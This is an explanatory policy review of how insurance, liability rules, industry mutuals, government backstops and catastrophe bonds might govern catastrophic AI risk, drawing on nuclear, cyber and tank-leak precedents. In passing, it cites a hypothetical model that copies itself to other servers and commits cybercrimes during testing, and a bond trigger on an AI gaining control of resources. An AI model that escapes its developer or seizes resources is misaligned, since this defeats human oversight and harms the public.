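Petrol stations in the American Midwest were an unusually good test of whether insurers' prices change behaviour. Underground steel tanks rust and leak fuel, which can contaminate drinking water. In the late 1980s, federal rules began requiring tank owners to show that they could pay for a leak, either by buying at least $1 million of private insurance or by joining a state fund. Many owners were small businesses, and a bad leak could easily cost more than all the profit a station was likely to make. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) finds that fines are a poor deterrent for such firms because they can escape what they owe by declaring bankruptcy. The paper concludes that insurance can produce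 the best level of care even where fines and compulsory safety measures do not.

Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a fund that charged every owner the same fee per tank, whatever its condition, and got most of its money from a fuel tax. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and made tank owners buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) uses this difference to compare the states over 14 years.

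The table shows what three private insurers charged in 1997 for a station with three tanks. The last column assumes a fee of $100 per tank, which was typical of state funds.

| Year installed and type of tank | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C | State fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, fibreglass with double-walled pipes | $1,350 | $825 | $1,320 | $300 |
| 1991, coated steel | $1,500 | $1,250 | $1,320 | $300 |
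| 1985, bare steel with rust protection | $3,500 | $1,500 | $2,563 | $300 |
| 1975, bare steel without rust protection | Refused cover | $3,800 | $5,610 | $300 |

After Michigan switched to private insurance, the share of its tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to the neighbouring states. Yin, Kunreuther and White estimate that Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, which saved about $400 million at an average clean-up cost of $125,000. The insurers' prices gave owners a reason to close or replace old tanks before they leaked. A double-walled tank cost roughly $2,600–3,000 more than a single-walled one, but it saved more than $5,300 in premiums over thirty years, discounted at 5% a year.

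Comparisons like this often mislead because careful and careless companies choose different insurance. The Michigan comparison avoids this problem because every owner had good reason to use the cheap state fund while it lasted. When the state closed the fund, it also expected a worse leak problem than its neighbours, so the improvement would probably not have happened anyway. Owners with private insurance might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, but they risked fines of $11,000 a day, and a buyer would normally have tested the soil before purchasing the station.

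The study shows that insurance priced to risk prevents more accidents than insurance that ignores risk, but it does not show that insured owners were more careful than they would have been without insurance, which Abraham and Schwarcz doubt. On that question, Trout cites Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), a study of oil and gas companies, as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes when companies might otherwise escape their debts through bankruptcy.

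Insurance for tanks is also much easier to price than insurance for AI models. An insurer can find out a tank's age and material, and engineers know that leaks are usually caused by rust. The US still had about 6,300 new leaks a year when the study appeared, enough for insurers to check their prices against experience. A $1 million policy would also cover all but the first $5,000 or $10,000 of a typical leak's cost. The station was therefore in much the same position as the developer with $100 billion of cover, whose premium reflected nearly all the harm it might do.

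Trout cites both papers on tanks as evidence that insurance makes companies safer when pollution is catastrophic. But elsewhere he defines a catastrophe as a loss above $100 million, which is 800 times the average cost of a tank leak, so the tank studies are better evidence about small, fairly common accidents.

Trout reports less favourable results for frequent, minor pollution. He cites work on pollution liability insurance in China by Shiyi Chen and colleagues (2022) as evidence that cover can make firms' environmental performance worse, and another Chinese study by Beibei Shi and colleagues (2023) as evidence of a weak improvement at best. Trout thinks the size of the possible loss explains why insurance worked better for tanks, but tank leaks were small losses too. The close link between a tank's condition and its premium seems a more likely explanation for Michigan's success.

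### What cyber insurance did for security

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would identify the best defences and reward companies for adopting them, as fire insurers do with sprinklers. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that cyber insurers mostly did not do this, and that AI insurers probably won't either. Schwarcz also wrote the critique with Abraham, so the two sceptical arguments are not independent.

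Most cyber insurers base the premium on a client's revenue and industry, because the client's security is hard to assess. To assess it, they rely on long questionnaires, which miss important details. For example, a company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even though some of its old accounts need only a password. Insurance gives a company little reason to pay for better security if doing so doesn't lower the premium. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder to assess. They cite a 2025 Accenture survey in which only 20% of companies were confident they could secure their generative AI models against cyber risks.

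Insurers could hire experts to examine each client, but Schwarcz and Wolff write in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that brokers and clients press insurers to keep checks light. An insurer that asks too much may lose the client to a less demanding rival. Insurers also lack good evidence about which defences work. The lawyers that insurers supply after an attack sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were in place, in case someone suing the client obtains the report.

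Neither article compares the security of insured and uninsured companies, so Schwarcz and Wolff have no measured effect comparable to the 20% fall in tank leaks. They argue from how insurers set prices. But cyber risk is much more like AI risk than the risk of tank leaks is, because the technology changes quickly and attackers adapt to new defences. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may do better with narrower AI risks such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are hard to hide and common enough to give insurers useful data.

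Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have begun to solve this problem. Some now scan clients' systems continuously instead of sending a yearly questionnaire. Insurers have also agreed on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack. An insurer that can't work out the right discount for a safeguard can still refuse to cover companies without it. This requires less precise information than setting a discount, but the insurer still has to know which safeguards matter and check that clients use them.

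Trout also argues that crude prices can reduce risk by discouraging dangerous activity. Suppose the developer with $100 billion of cover has an insurer that can measure how much it does but not how carefully. If the developer halves its activity, and with it the chance of disaster, its premium falls by $500 million a year. It would therefore give up that half of its business if that half earned less than $500 million a year. The $300 million precaution would not lower its premium, so the developer would do less but have no reason to be more careful. Trout accepts this because he thinks competition makes AI companies release models too quickly and too widely, and he would welcome a premium that slowed them down.

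A premium based on activity would slow a developer only if the coverage limit were high. With $2 billion of cover, a developer that halved its activity would save just $10 million a year in premium. The insurer would also have to measure the right kind of activity. One of Trout's examples of a catastrophe is a model that copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes while its developer is still testing it. If the premium were based on sales, the developer would pay nothing for that model, because it has no customers yet.

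Trout's preferred solution is a specialist insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own. Members of a mutual share the savings from preventing losses, so they have a reason to watch one another and to pay for safety research. They also know more about the technology than an outside insurer does. This is the strongest part of Trout's reply, because Abraham and Schwarcz agree that specialists can be effective at reducing losses. Most of the prominent successes Trout found in the literature involve mutuals. But companies that already cooperate well may be more likely to form a mutual, so the mutual structure may not fully explain those successes.

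Trout's main example is the nuclear industry. Serious safety incidents at US plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten, and he credits insurers with a good part of the improvement. Regulators and operators also changed their methods over the same period, and he does not separate the insurers' effect from theirs. His employer, AIUC, sells AI insurance and could benefit if policymakers saw such insurance as a safeguard, although the company might gain little from a mutual insurer owned by AI developers.

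### Strict liability and negligence

As the Dali claim showed, liability insurance covers only what the policyholder legally owes. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group on frontier AI that insurance would probably not work without liability. The group's draft report had suggested that insurance might be enough on its own.

The kind of liability matters too. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. In theory, a court judging negligence should ask whether a precaution would have prevented more harm than it cost, but in practice, as Trout notes, courts mostly compare the company with the rest of its industry.

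Suppose no developer takes the $300 million precaution. After a catastrophe, a court applying negligence might find that the developer owed nothing because it had done as much as its competitors. An insurer that expected this ruling would see little benefit in the precaution, even if it had sold $100 billion of cover. Under strict liability, the developer would owe the full $100 billion whether or not it had taken the precaution, so halving the chance of disaster would save the insurer $500 million a year on average.

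An insurer that covered the whole industry might even oppose the precaution under a negligence rule. If one developer adopted it, courts could start to expect it from the others, and the insurer would face claims it would previously have defeated. It would still want careless developers to catch up with the industry's usual practice, but it would have less interest in improving that practice. Trout thinks it might support higher standards anyway if the risk were very large or if those standards made its losses more predictable. He recommends a single specialist insurer because it could keep the benefits of its safety research, but given these incentives, it would work best under strict liability.

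Under a negligence rule, insurers can also reduce claims by making fault harder to prove. In cyber insurance, the lawyers they supply have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked. This may help the company in court, but it also keeps the company from learning how to prevent the next attack. Strict liability makes evidence of fault less valuable to the people suing, though they would still have to show that the developer's model caused their loss, which lawyers could contest.

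Trout and his critics agree that governments should require more disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. But Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the act limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The reports could help insurers set prices, but such small penalties would add almost nothing to a large developer's incentive to take care.

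Supporters of strict liability often point to workers' compensation. In the 1910s US states began making employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, and insurers sent engineers to inspect factories. Trout reports that injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, but factories also changed in many other ways, so the fall alone proves little about insurance. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite more direct evidence that workplaces became safer when insurers based premiums on each employer's past claims, especially at larger firms. Those firms had enough accidents for their premiums to reflect how safe they were. A frontier AI developer facing a once-a-century loss would have too few accidents for that.

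Mark Geistfeld, a scholar of accident law, objects that strict liability could leave the public worse off even if it made AI safer. Robinette, who edits a blog on the subject, has published a summary of his argument. Many victims already have health insurance or other cover. If companies must also insure against liability for the same injuries, they will raise prices to cover the cost, and the public will in effect pay twice to insure the same loss. Geistfeld thinks the extra cost could exceed the benefit of fewer accidents.

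His objection is most persuasive for ordinary injuries, such as those a household robot might cause. It has less force for a catastrophe that destroys businesses or closes hospitals across several countries, because most of those losses would be uninsured, as most cyber losses are today, and there would be no coverage to duplicate. A legislature could also limit strict liability to catastrophes and keep negligence for everyday accidents.

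Strict liability alone would not change the decision of the developer with $10 billion of assets. In the example, the developer would already owe victims the full $100 billion. Without insurance, it would still save only $50 million a year by taking the precaution, because it cannot pay more than it has.

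## Compulsory cover, industry mutuals and government backstops

Liability alone has little effect on a developer that cannot pay damages, so several researchers would also require developers to buy insurance. Insurers offer AI cover in the tens of millions of dollars, far less than a catastrophe would cost. Most proposals therefore divide the loss into layers, with private insurers paying first, the AI industry next and the government last. American nuclear power has used a similar arrangement for decades.

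### How US reactor owners share the cost of an accident

In the 1950s, utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, which private insurers did not offer. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the Act, a reactor's owner takes on all liability to the public for a nuclear accident, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences. It must buy as much liability insurance as the market sells and promise to help pay for accidents at other companies' reactors. In return, the Act caps the owner's liability.

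The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) give the current amounts for an accident at one large reactor.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers, through the pool American Nuclear Insurers | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
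| Surcharge on the second | The same owners, up to 5% more | $0.75 billion |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | Not fixed |

Some accounts, including the one by Trout and colleagues, still use an older figure of about $13 billion for the second layer. Owners pay this money after an accident instead of setting it aside beforehand. Each reactor's bill is capped at $24.7 million a year, so collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years.

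For large reactors, Congress has promised only to decide whether victims need more help beyond the first two layers, and the Act names no source for the money. Many descriptions of the Act overstate this as a third layer carried by the government. The government makes a firmer promise for reactors below 100 megawatts, whose owners need far less insurance and owe nothing to the second layer. For a plant with $74 million of private cover, the government would pay up to the next $486 million, for a total limit of $560 million.

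The first layer is cheap. A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22% of the $500 million limit. If the pool's members had to set aside the full $500 million for each site, the capital alone would cost $25 million a year at the rate used earlier. The members probably charge so little because each carries a small share and uses the same capital to support other business. American Nuclear Insurers also sells the $500 million as a lifetime limit for the site that does not reset each year.

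The second layer gives owners a reason to watch one another, but it does little to penalize the owner responsible for an accident. Suppose an accident costs $10.5 billion. After insurers pay the first $500 million, owners owe about $105 million for each of the 95 reactors, including the one that failed. If the owner of a single reactor halved its accident risk, it would keep only about 1% of the resulting saving in this layer. The arrangement depends on inspectors, regulators and other owners to discourage carelessness.

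No accident has yet reached the second layer. The most expensive was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when insurers had $140 million available and eventually paid about $71 million. Supporters of the Act point out that adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses within days. Critics call the liability cap a subsidy because owners do not pay for damage above it. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that owners' liability for a similar American accident would stop at $47.8 billion.

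### Terrorism cover in the United States and Britain

The US terrorism programme splits losses between each insurer and the government, with no layer in between that the whole industry pays for. Under the terms Congress renewed in 2019, each insurer first bears losses up to 20% of its yearly premiums in the lines the programme covers, and the government then pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $700 million of claims would pay $300 million, and the government $400 million. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this cover. After a moderate attack, the Treasury must recover money through surcharges on commercial policyholders, but after a very large one it may not have to.

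Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders or insurers less careful. Because of the surcharges, "straight subsidy" is an overstatement for moderate attacks, though not for the largest.

Britain set up its own scheme, Pool Re, in 1993, after bombings by the Provisional Irish Republican Army drove commercial reinsurers out of the market. Pool Re is a mutual that reinsures its member insurers against terrorism. It builds a fund from their premiums and pays the Treasury for a guarantee. If claims exhausted the fund, the Treasury would lend Pool Re the difference, and future premiums would repay the loan. CSIS notes that Pool Re has covered physical damage from cyber terrorism since 2018, so a government can extend such a scheme to a new technology.

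For AI, there is a stronger case for the British approach of paying for the guarantee in advance. The owner of an office tower can do little to prevent terrorism, so free protection distorts few of the owner's decisions. But an AI developer controls how it tests, secures and releases its models, and a free guarantee could distort all of those choices.

### A narrow mandate on a few developers

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares two ways of requiring AI companies to buy insurance. In the first, many developers and users of AI must buy around $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. Trout expects insurers to compete for this business, exclude catastrophes if the law lets them, and mostly wait for claims before working out the right price. One insurance insider told him that an insurer would at best form a working group on the catastrophic risks, and at worst assign them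 to someone who was already busy.

Trout prefers a mandate with these terms:

- It applies only to the few developers at the frontier.
- Each must carry about $2 billion of liability cover or more.
- The cover is for named catastrophes, including failures of critical infrastructure, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and widespread failures of AI agents.
- Insurers may not exclude those events.
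- The insurer must have a high rating for financial strength and cannot be a pure captive, meaning one that covers only its parent.

Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of such cover, at a yearly premium of 6–10% of the limit, which is 27 to 45 times the rate for a nuclear site. He expects private supply to fail much above $500 million. Insurers have the money to cover more, since shipping insurers had arranged $3.1 billion of cover for the Dali, but those insurers had decades of claims to learn from. Trout's estimate describes what insurers are willing to sell now.

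He bars pure captives because the largest companies could use them to meet the requirement with their own money. Outsiders would then have no reason to question those companies' safety, and the remaining developers might be too few to support an insurer of their own.

Trout suggests two ways to fill the gap in supply. Developers could form a mutual, which would return any surplus to them and could borrow their engineers to assess risk. If they failed to agree, regulators could create a joint underwriting association, a pool that insurers must join. Trout expects the pool to charge much more than the mutual, and would use the threat of it to push developers towards the mutual.

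A mutual could make the cover cheaper by sharing capital among its members. Suppose five developers each need $2 billion of cover and each has a 1% chance a year of a claim for the full amount. An insurer that set aside $2 billion for one of them would charge $20 million a year for the expected loss and $100 million for capital. The total of $120 million is 6% of the limit, the bottom of the range insurers gave Trout. If the five shared one $2 billion fund and their accidents were independent, the fund would fall short in only about 0.1% of years, and each would pay $40 million a year.

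The saving disappears if one cause could lead to claims from all five members at once. Developers publish research, hire one another's staff and face the same attackers, so a method for defeating one model's safeguards may work on the others. To pay five claims at once, the mutual would need $10 billion, and each member's cost would return to $120 million.

The amount of cover is the weakest part of the proposal, because a $2 billion policy gives neither the developer nor its insurer much reason to pay for precautions against a $100 billion disaster. Trout relies less on the premium than on creating an institution whose only job is to study and reduce these risks. But that institution would have little financial reason to hire many engineers, because they could save it so little on claims.

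In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes liability rules to accompany compulsory cover. Developers would be strictly liable for what he calls critical AI occurrences, events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer and not, for example, a hospital's software supplier. An insurer would then face claims on one policy after a disaster instead of on dozens, which would reduce its accumulation risk. But the software supplier would have less reason to take care, unless the developer could recover money from it by contract.

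Trout would also limit liability, as the Price-Anderson Act does. He thinks a limit much above $200 billion would discourage companies from developing AI without making them any more careful. Under a $200 billion limit, a developer with a $2 billion policy could owe a hundred times what its insurer would pay, and most of that would go unpaid unless others covered losses above the policy's limit.

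### Three plans with higher layers

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers of cover: compulsory private liability insurance for frontier developers, a risk pool run by the industry, and federal reinsurance for the most extreme losses. It draws on American programmes for nuclear accidents, terrorism, crops, floods and medical malpractice. The pool would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses, whereas the nuclear industry shares only the losses from accidents too large for insurers. Private insurers learn to price recurring losses, and pooling them would hide which developer was causing them unless each developer's contributions varied with its loss record.

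Trout and colleagues sketch a scheme in which private insurers cover the first layer of losses, an industry mutual and catastrophe bonds cover the next, and the government covers the top. They describe the proportions as illustrative. CSIS reads the sketch as about $500 million from insurers and low tens of billions from an industry pool. If a disaster bankrupted one developer, the others might also have to pay what it still owed the victims, an arrangement known as residual liability. In exchange for covering the top layer, the government could demand premiums, better security and more openness. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether models help people build weapons.

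In a paper funded by the nonprofit Fathom, CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar backstop now but phase it in. Federal money should pay out only after the industry's own, and never replace it. The law should define in advance what kind of model failure counts, set how large the losses must be, and name the official who declares that the threshold has been met. Otherwise, CSIS warns, courts could spend the programme's first decade deciding what it covers, much as Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether NotPetya was an act of war.

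| Plan | Pays first | Pays next | Pays last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | Insurers, $500 million | All reactor owners, up to $15.8 billion | Congress decides |
| Trout's mandate | A mutual or compulsory pool, about $2 billion | The developer, as far as its assets go | Left for further research |
| Stetler | Compulsory private insurance | Federal reinsurance, with an industry pool for recurring losses | Not specified |
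| Trout and colleagues | Insurers | An industry mutual and catastrophe bonds | Government |
| CSIS | Insurers | An industry pool | Government, after better data exist |

CSIS wants a national incident database before a backstop, because a backstop without loss data would be "authorized in the dark". The database would help with everyday failures, but no feasible period of record-keeping would show how often catastrophes happen. If Congress waits for that evidence, it may not act until after a disaster, as with the terrorism programme, which began a year after the attacks that made it necessary. Congress could avoid that delay by passing the definitions and the industry layer now and adjusting the amounts later.

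The industry layer may also be harder to build for AI than for nuclear power. Ninety-five reactors can share $15.8 billion at about $166 million each. If five AI developers shared a $20 billion layer, each would owe $4 billion just after a catastrophe that might have driven away their customers and investors. Paying in advance would be safer, but at a five-point cost of capital, keeping $20 billion in a fund would cost each developer $200 million a year before any claims.

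### Insurance for research on dangerous pathogens

Laboratories pose a similar problem when they study viruses that could cause a pandemic. In 2017, Sebastian Farquhar, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposed a way to charge for that risk in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*. Experiments on H5N1 influenza had divided scientists. Supporters said the work would help prepare for a pandemic, while opponents feared that an accident or misuse could start one. A study for the US government quantified the risks but could only describe the benefits, so nobody could calculate the net benefit.

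The 2017 paper's solution requires an estimate of only the risk. An agency could commission an estimate of the expected harm, or the law could require laboratories to buy liability insurance and let insurers set the price. Either way, the charge would become part of the cost of the research. A funding body would decide whether the experiment was still worth its full cost, so scientists would continue to judge scientific merit.

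These two methods can produce very different prices. Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 1 million chance each year of starting a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. An agency that charged the expected loss would charge the project $10 million a year. An insurer would not cover $10 trillion, but it might sell a policy with a $10 billion limit, on which the expected loss is $10,000 a year. Because a pandemic would damage the insurer's other business at the same time, it might have to set aside the full limit, and that capital would cost $500 million.

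Compulsory insurance would thus cost fifty times as much as the agency's charge while covering a thousandth of the harm. Safe and dangerous laboratories would also pay almost the same premium, since nearly all of it would pay for capital. For risks this rare and large, the agency's estimate seems the better method, provided the agency is competent and independent. Insurance could still pay for smaller accidents, such as an infected worker passing a disease to a few neighbours.

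### Bailouts and underpriced guarantees

People may take more risk if they expect the government to rescue them, an effect economists call charity hazard. In the earlier example, a developer with $10 billion of assets saved $50 million a year by halving the chance of disaster. If it thought the government would rescue it half the time, it would save $25 million a year.

Trout and colleagues reply that this expectation already exists, because no government can credibly promise to abandon the public, or an industry it considers vital, after a catastrophe. A formal backstop would at least let the government charge for the protection and set conditions beforehand. This argument is persuasive if the charge reflects the risk. But a formal promise is more certain than a hoped-for rescue, so providing it free would make the problem worse.

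The government could pay victims first and then claim whatever the developer had left, so shareholders would still lose their entire investment. The Price-Anderson Act gives reactor owners less incentive to prevent accidents than this would, because it limits what they owe.

A government layer also has a financial advantage, because a government can borrow after a disaster instead of holding capital before it. Suppose the layer is worth $50 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of paying in full. The government could cover its expected loss by charging $50 million a year. Private investors who set aside the whole amount would charge $2.55 billion, because they would also want $2.5 billion for the idle capital. If the government adjusted its price to the risk, a developer that halved the chance of disaster would save $25 million a year, the same saving it would get from private investors.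 Taxpayers would carry the risk of a very bad year, and officials would have to estimate the odds without competitors to check them.

Insurers might keep the savings from cheap public reinsurance instead of passing them on to customers. In *A Federal Reinsurer Could Help—If It Serves the Public Interest*, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, expects this to happen under a proposed federal reinsurance programme for property unless the law prevents it. The group would also require insurers to share data and support measures that reduce damage, because otherwise the programme would grow as the danger grew. The same conditions would suit an AI backstop, where there might be few insurers and weak competition.

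Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that the problem is serious enough to need special measures. They argued in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS answers that, if they are right, a backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But a guarantee can change behaviour even if it never pays out, and private insurers have less reason to develop cover that the government offers more cheaply. Abraham and Sharkey's argument is stronger for everyday losses than for catastrophes, since cyber insurers still exclude many of the largest events.

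### Barriers to entry and weak supervision

Compulsory cover could protect the largest developers from competition, because premiums would take a larger share of smaller companies' revenue. At a premium of 6% of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million a year. That is about 0.4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026, but 24% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. Trout would require cover only from frontier developers, and suggests that if the law included smaller developers, they could carry less cover in proportion to their activity. Lower requirements would reduce the burden on small companies but leave victims with less money if one of them caused a large disaster. Under the rules for small nuclear reactors, the government pays part of that shortfall.

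A mutual could create another barrier, because its existing members would set the terms for newcomers. A regulator might need to guarantee every qualified developer the right to buy cover and to appeal against its price.

Effective private rules might also discourage governments from building their own expertise. Trout accepts this concern and says a full answer would need a separate paper, but he argues that private and public rules can strengthen each other. Insurers helped develop the airbag and then lobbied for the government to require it, and the threat of regulation can keep private supervisors strict. Nuclear power is an example of this, since federal inspectors work alongside the insurers' inspectors. But insurance there supplements strong regulation, so the example is not evidence that insurance can replace regulation.

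Members of a mutual might also go easy on one another. In the five-member fund described above, a developer whose carelessness raised its chance of a claim from 1% to 2% would cost each of the other four members an average of $4 million a year, about what Anthropic earned every hour in the first half of 2026. A member might well ignore a rival's mistakes to avoid scrutiny of its own. It might instead exaggerate them to delay the rival's next model.

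Trout cites nuclear power as a case where peers have been strict with one another. Reactor owners have a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage at their own plants. It requires members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute raised them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and two of the utility's top executives lost their jobs.

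That pressure worked partly because another serious accident could have turned the public against every reactor, and partly because a regulator was ready to act. AI developers share the concern about public backlash to some extent. But utilities then mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor. AI developers compete for the same customers, and sharing a safety method may reveal how a model works. An AI mutual would therefore need inspectors its members could not dismiss and a duty to report serious failures to the government.

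### What Congress was considering in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal law required frontier AI developers to carry insurance against catastrophes. Illinois and New York had laws requiring developers to have outside audits, but not this insurance. Members of Congress had made several proposals on developers' liability, but none had become law.

- **A Senate draft from September.** As Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.
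- **A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy.** It would make those who develop or operate AI agents liable for hacking incidents, under both civil and criminal law, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.
- **The CLAIM Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
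- **The SAFE AI Act.** Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but no insurance requirement. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

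The Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this to lead to disputes over who pays.

Clearer liability would give insurers something to cover and might persuade developers to buy more insurance. The form of liability would affect how much that insurance improved developers' safety. A duty of care resembles negligence, so an insurer might do little to raise standards across the industry. Liability for a model's unintended actions could come closer to strict liability, depending on the final wording. Criminal liability could deter executives even if their company had nothing left to pay, because they would face punishment themselves and insurance could not cover a prison sentence.

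## Catastrophe bonds for AI

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors before any disaster, whereas mutuals, pools and backstops raise it from insurers, AI developers and taxpayers. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) suggested that a very large AI incident might prompt a market in such bonds. A year later, Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil proposed starting one without waiting for such an incident.

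### Where the money goes

In 2023, the insurer Axis bought protection against large cyber attacks through a catastrophe bond. The buyer of protection in such a deal is called the sponsor. A separate company with no other business sells the bonds to investors and holds their money as collateral, here in a US Treasury money market fund. Investors receive the fund's earnings plus 9.75% a year for two years (Insurance Journal, 2023). The sponsor pays the 9.75%, and this section calls the sponsor's payment the coupon. On $100 million of bonds, the coupon is $9.75 million a year. If the fund earns 4%, investors receive $13.75 million a year in total.

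If the trigger occurs during those two years, the company pays some or all of the collateral to the sponsor, and investors lose that amount. Otherwise they get their money back when the bond matures.

The sponsor doesn't have to worry that its insurer will run out of money, because the cash is already set aside. But $100 million of cover always ties up $100 million, whereas the well-diversified reinsurer in the earlier example needed only $25 million. Sponsors therefore use bonds sparingly. Cyber catastrophe bonds totalled $1.235 billion at the end of 2025, according to AM Best figures in Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*.

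Investors in those bonds already carry some AI risk, since attackers could use an AI model to cause a loss the bonds cover. Artemis, which reports on this market, warned in April 2026 that new kinds of attack could change the risk during a bond's term. The investment manager Man Group thinks existing bonds are fairly well protected, because they pay out only after a single event causes very large losses (Artemis (2026)).

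### A coupon that depends on safety

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose that frontier developers sponsor bonds directly rather than through an insurer. Developers might do so voluntarily to protect themselves from lawsuits, or a regulator could require a minimum amount of bond cover as a condition of their licence. Weil is a law professor. Reti runs Exona Lab, a start-up that measures AI risk and helps clients manage their exposure to it, so a market in AI bonds would create demand for its services.

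Each developer would pay a base coupon plus a surcharge that rose or fell with its score on a Catastrophic Risk Index. An industry consortium or standards body would compile the index from outside audits and dangerous-capability tests like those from the evaluator METR and Britain's AI Safety Institute. Developers would have to publish measures of risk and give auditors access. Reti and Weil compare the index to a credit rating, which makes borrowing cheaper for companies that lenders consider safe.

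Their estimate of the cost starts from an expected loss of 2% of the investors' money each year. If every payout took the whole bond, that would mean one payout in 50 years on average. They add four to six times the expected loss as compensation for the risk:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million total would buy about $357 million of cover at an annual price of 14% of the amount covered, or $500 million at 10%.

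The 2% is a guess, with no model or loss record behind it. Reti and Weil cite past bonds with multiples of roughly two to five, but their own multiple is five to seven if you divide the whole coupon by the expected loss, as investors normally do. This is still reasonable for a new and poorly understood risk. The latest cyber bond from the insurer Beazley pays 5.1 to 8.5 times its expected loss, depending on the class of bond, while property catastrophe bonds averaged 2.97 times in 2025. Beazley's 2024 bonds paid 10.5 to 11.3 times. If AI bonds had to pay 11 times their expected loss, the same $50 million would buy only $227 million of cover.

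The formula also fails for rarer disasters. For an event with a 0.1% chance each year, it gives a coupon of 0.5% to 0.7%, and few investors would risk their whole principal for so little. At the five-point cost of capital used earlier, investors would want 5.1%.

Even $500 million is very small compared with the losses Reti and Weil have in mind, which include an AI-run cyber attack that severely damages the power grid. It would have covered less than a fifth of the Dali claim, and would cover 0.5% of a $100 billion catastrophe. Reti and Weil call their estimate a floor and think the market could reach $3–5 billion within years. That would cover 3–5% of a $100 billion catastrophe, but it would be two and a half to four times the size of today's cyber bond market.

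The incentive to be safer would also be small. A developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year if a better score cut its coupon from 14% to 10%. With $1 billion of cover it would save $40 million a year, still far less than the $300 million cost of the precaution in the earlier example. A regulator could make the surcharge steeper, but then it would work more like a tax on unsafe developers, and it would be odd for investors to receive the proceeds.

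### What would release the money

A bond's contract has to define the trigger precisely enough that nobody can dispute it after a disaster. Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Speed | Accuracy | Effect on the developer's incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Years | Close to what the developer owes | The payout depends on the developer's own conduct |
| A measured event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources | Days or weeks | Depends on how well the measurement tracks the harm | The developer keeps any saving from limiting the damage, but may be able to influence the measurement |
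| AI losses across the industry pass a threshold | Months or longer | Good for the industry, poor for one company | Weak, because a careful developer's bond pays out for a careless one's failure |

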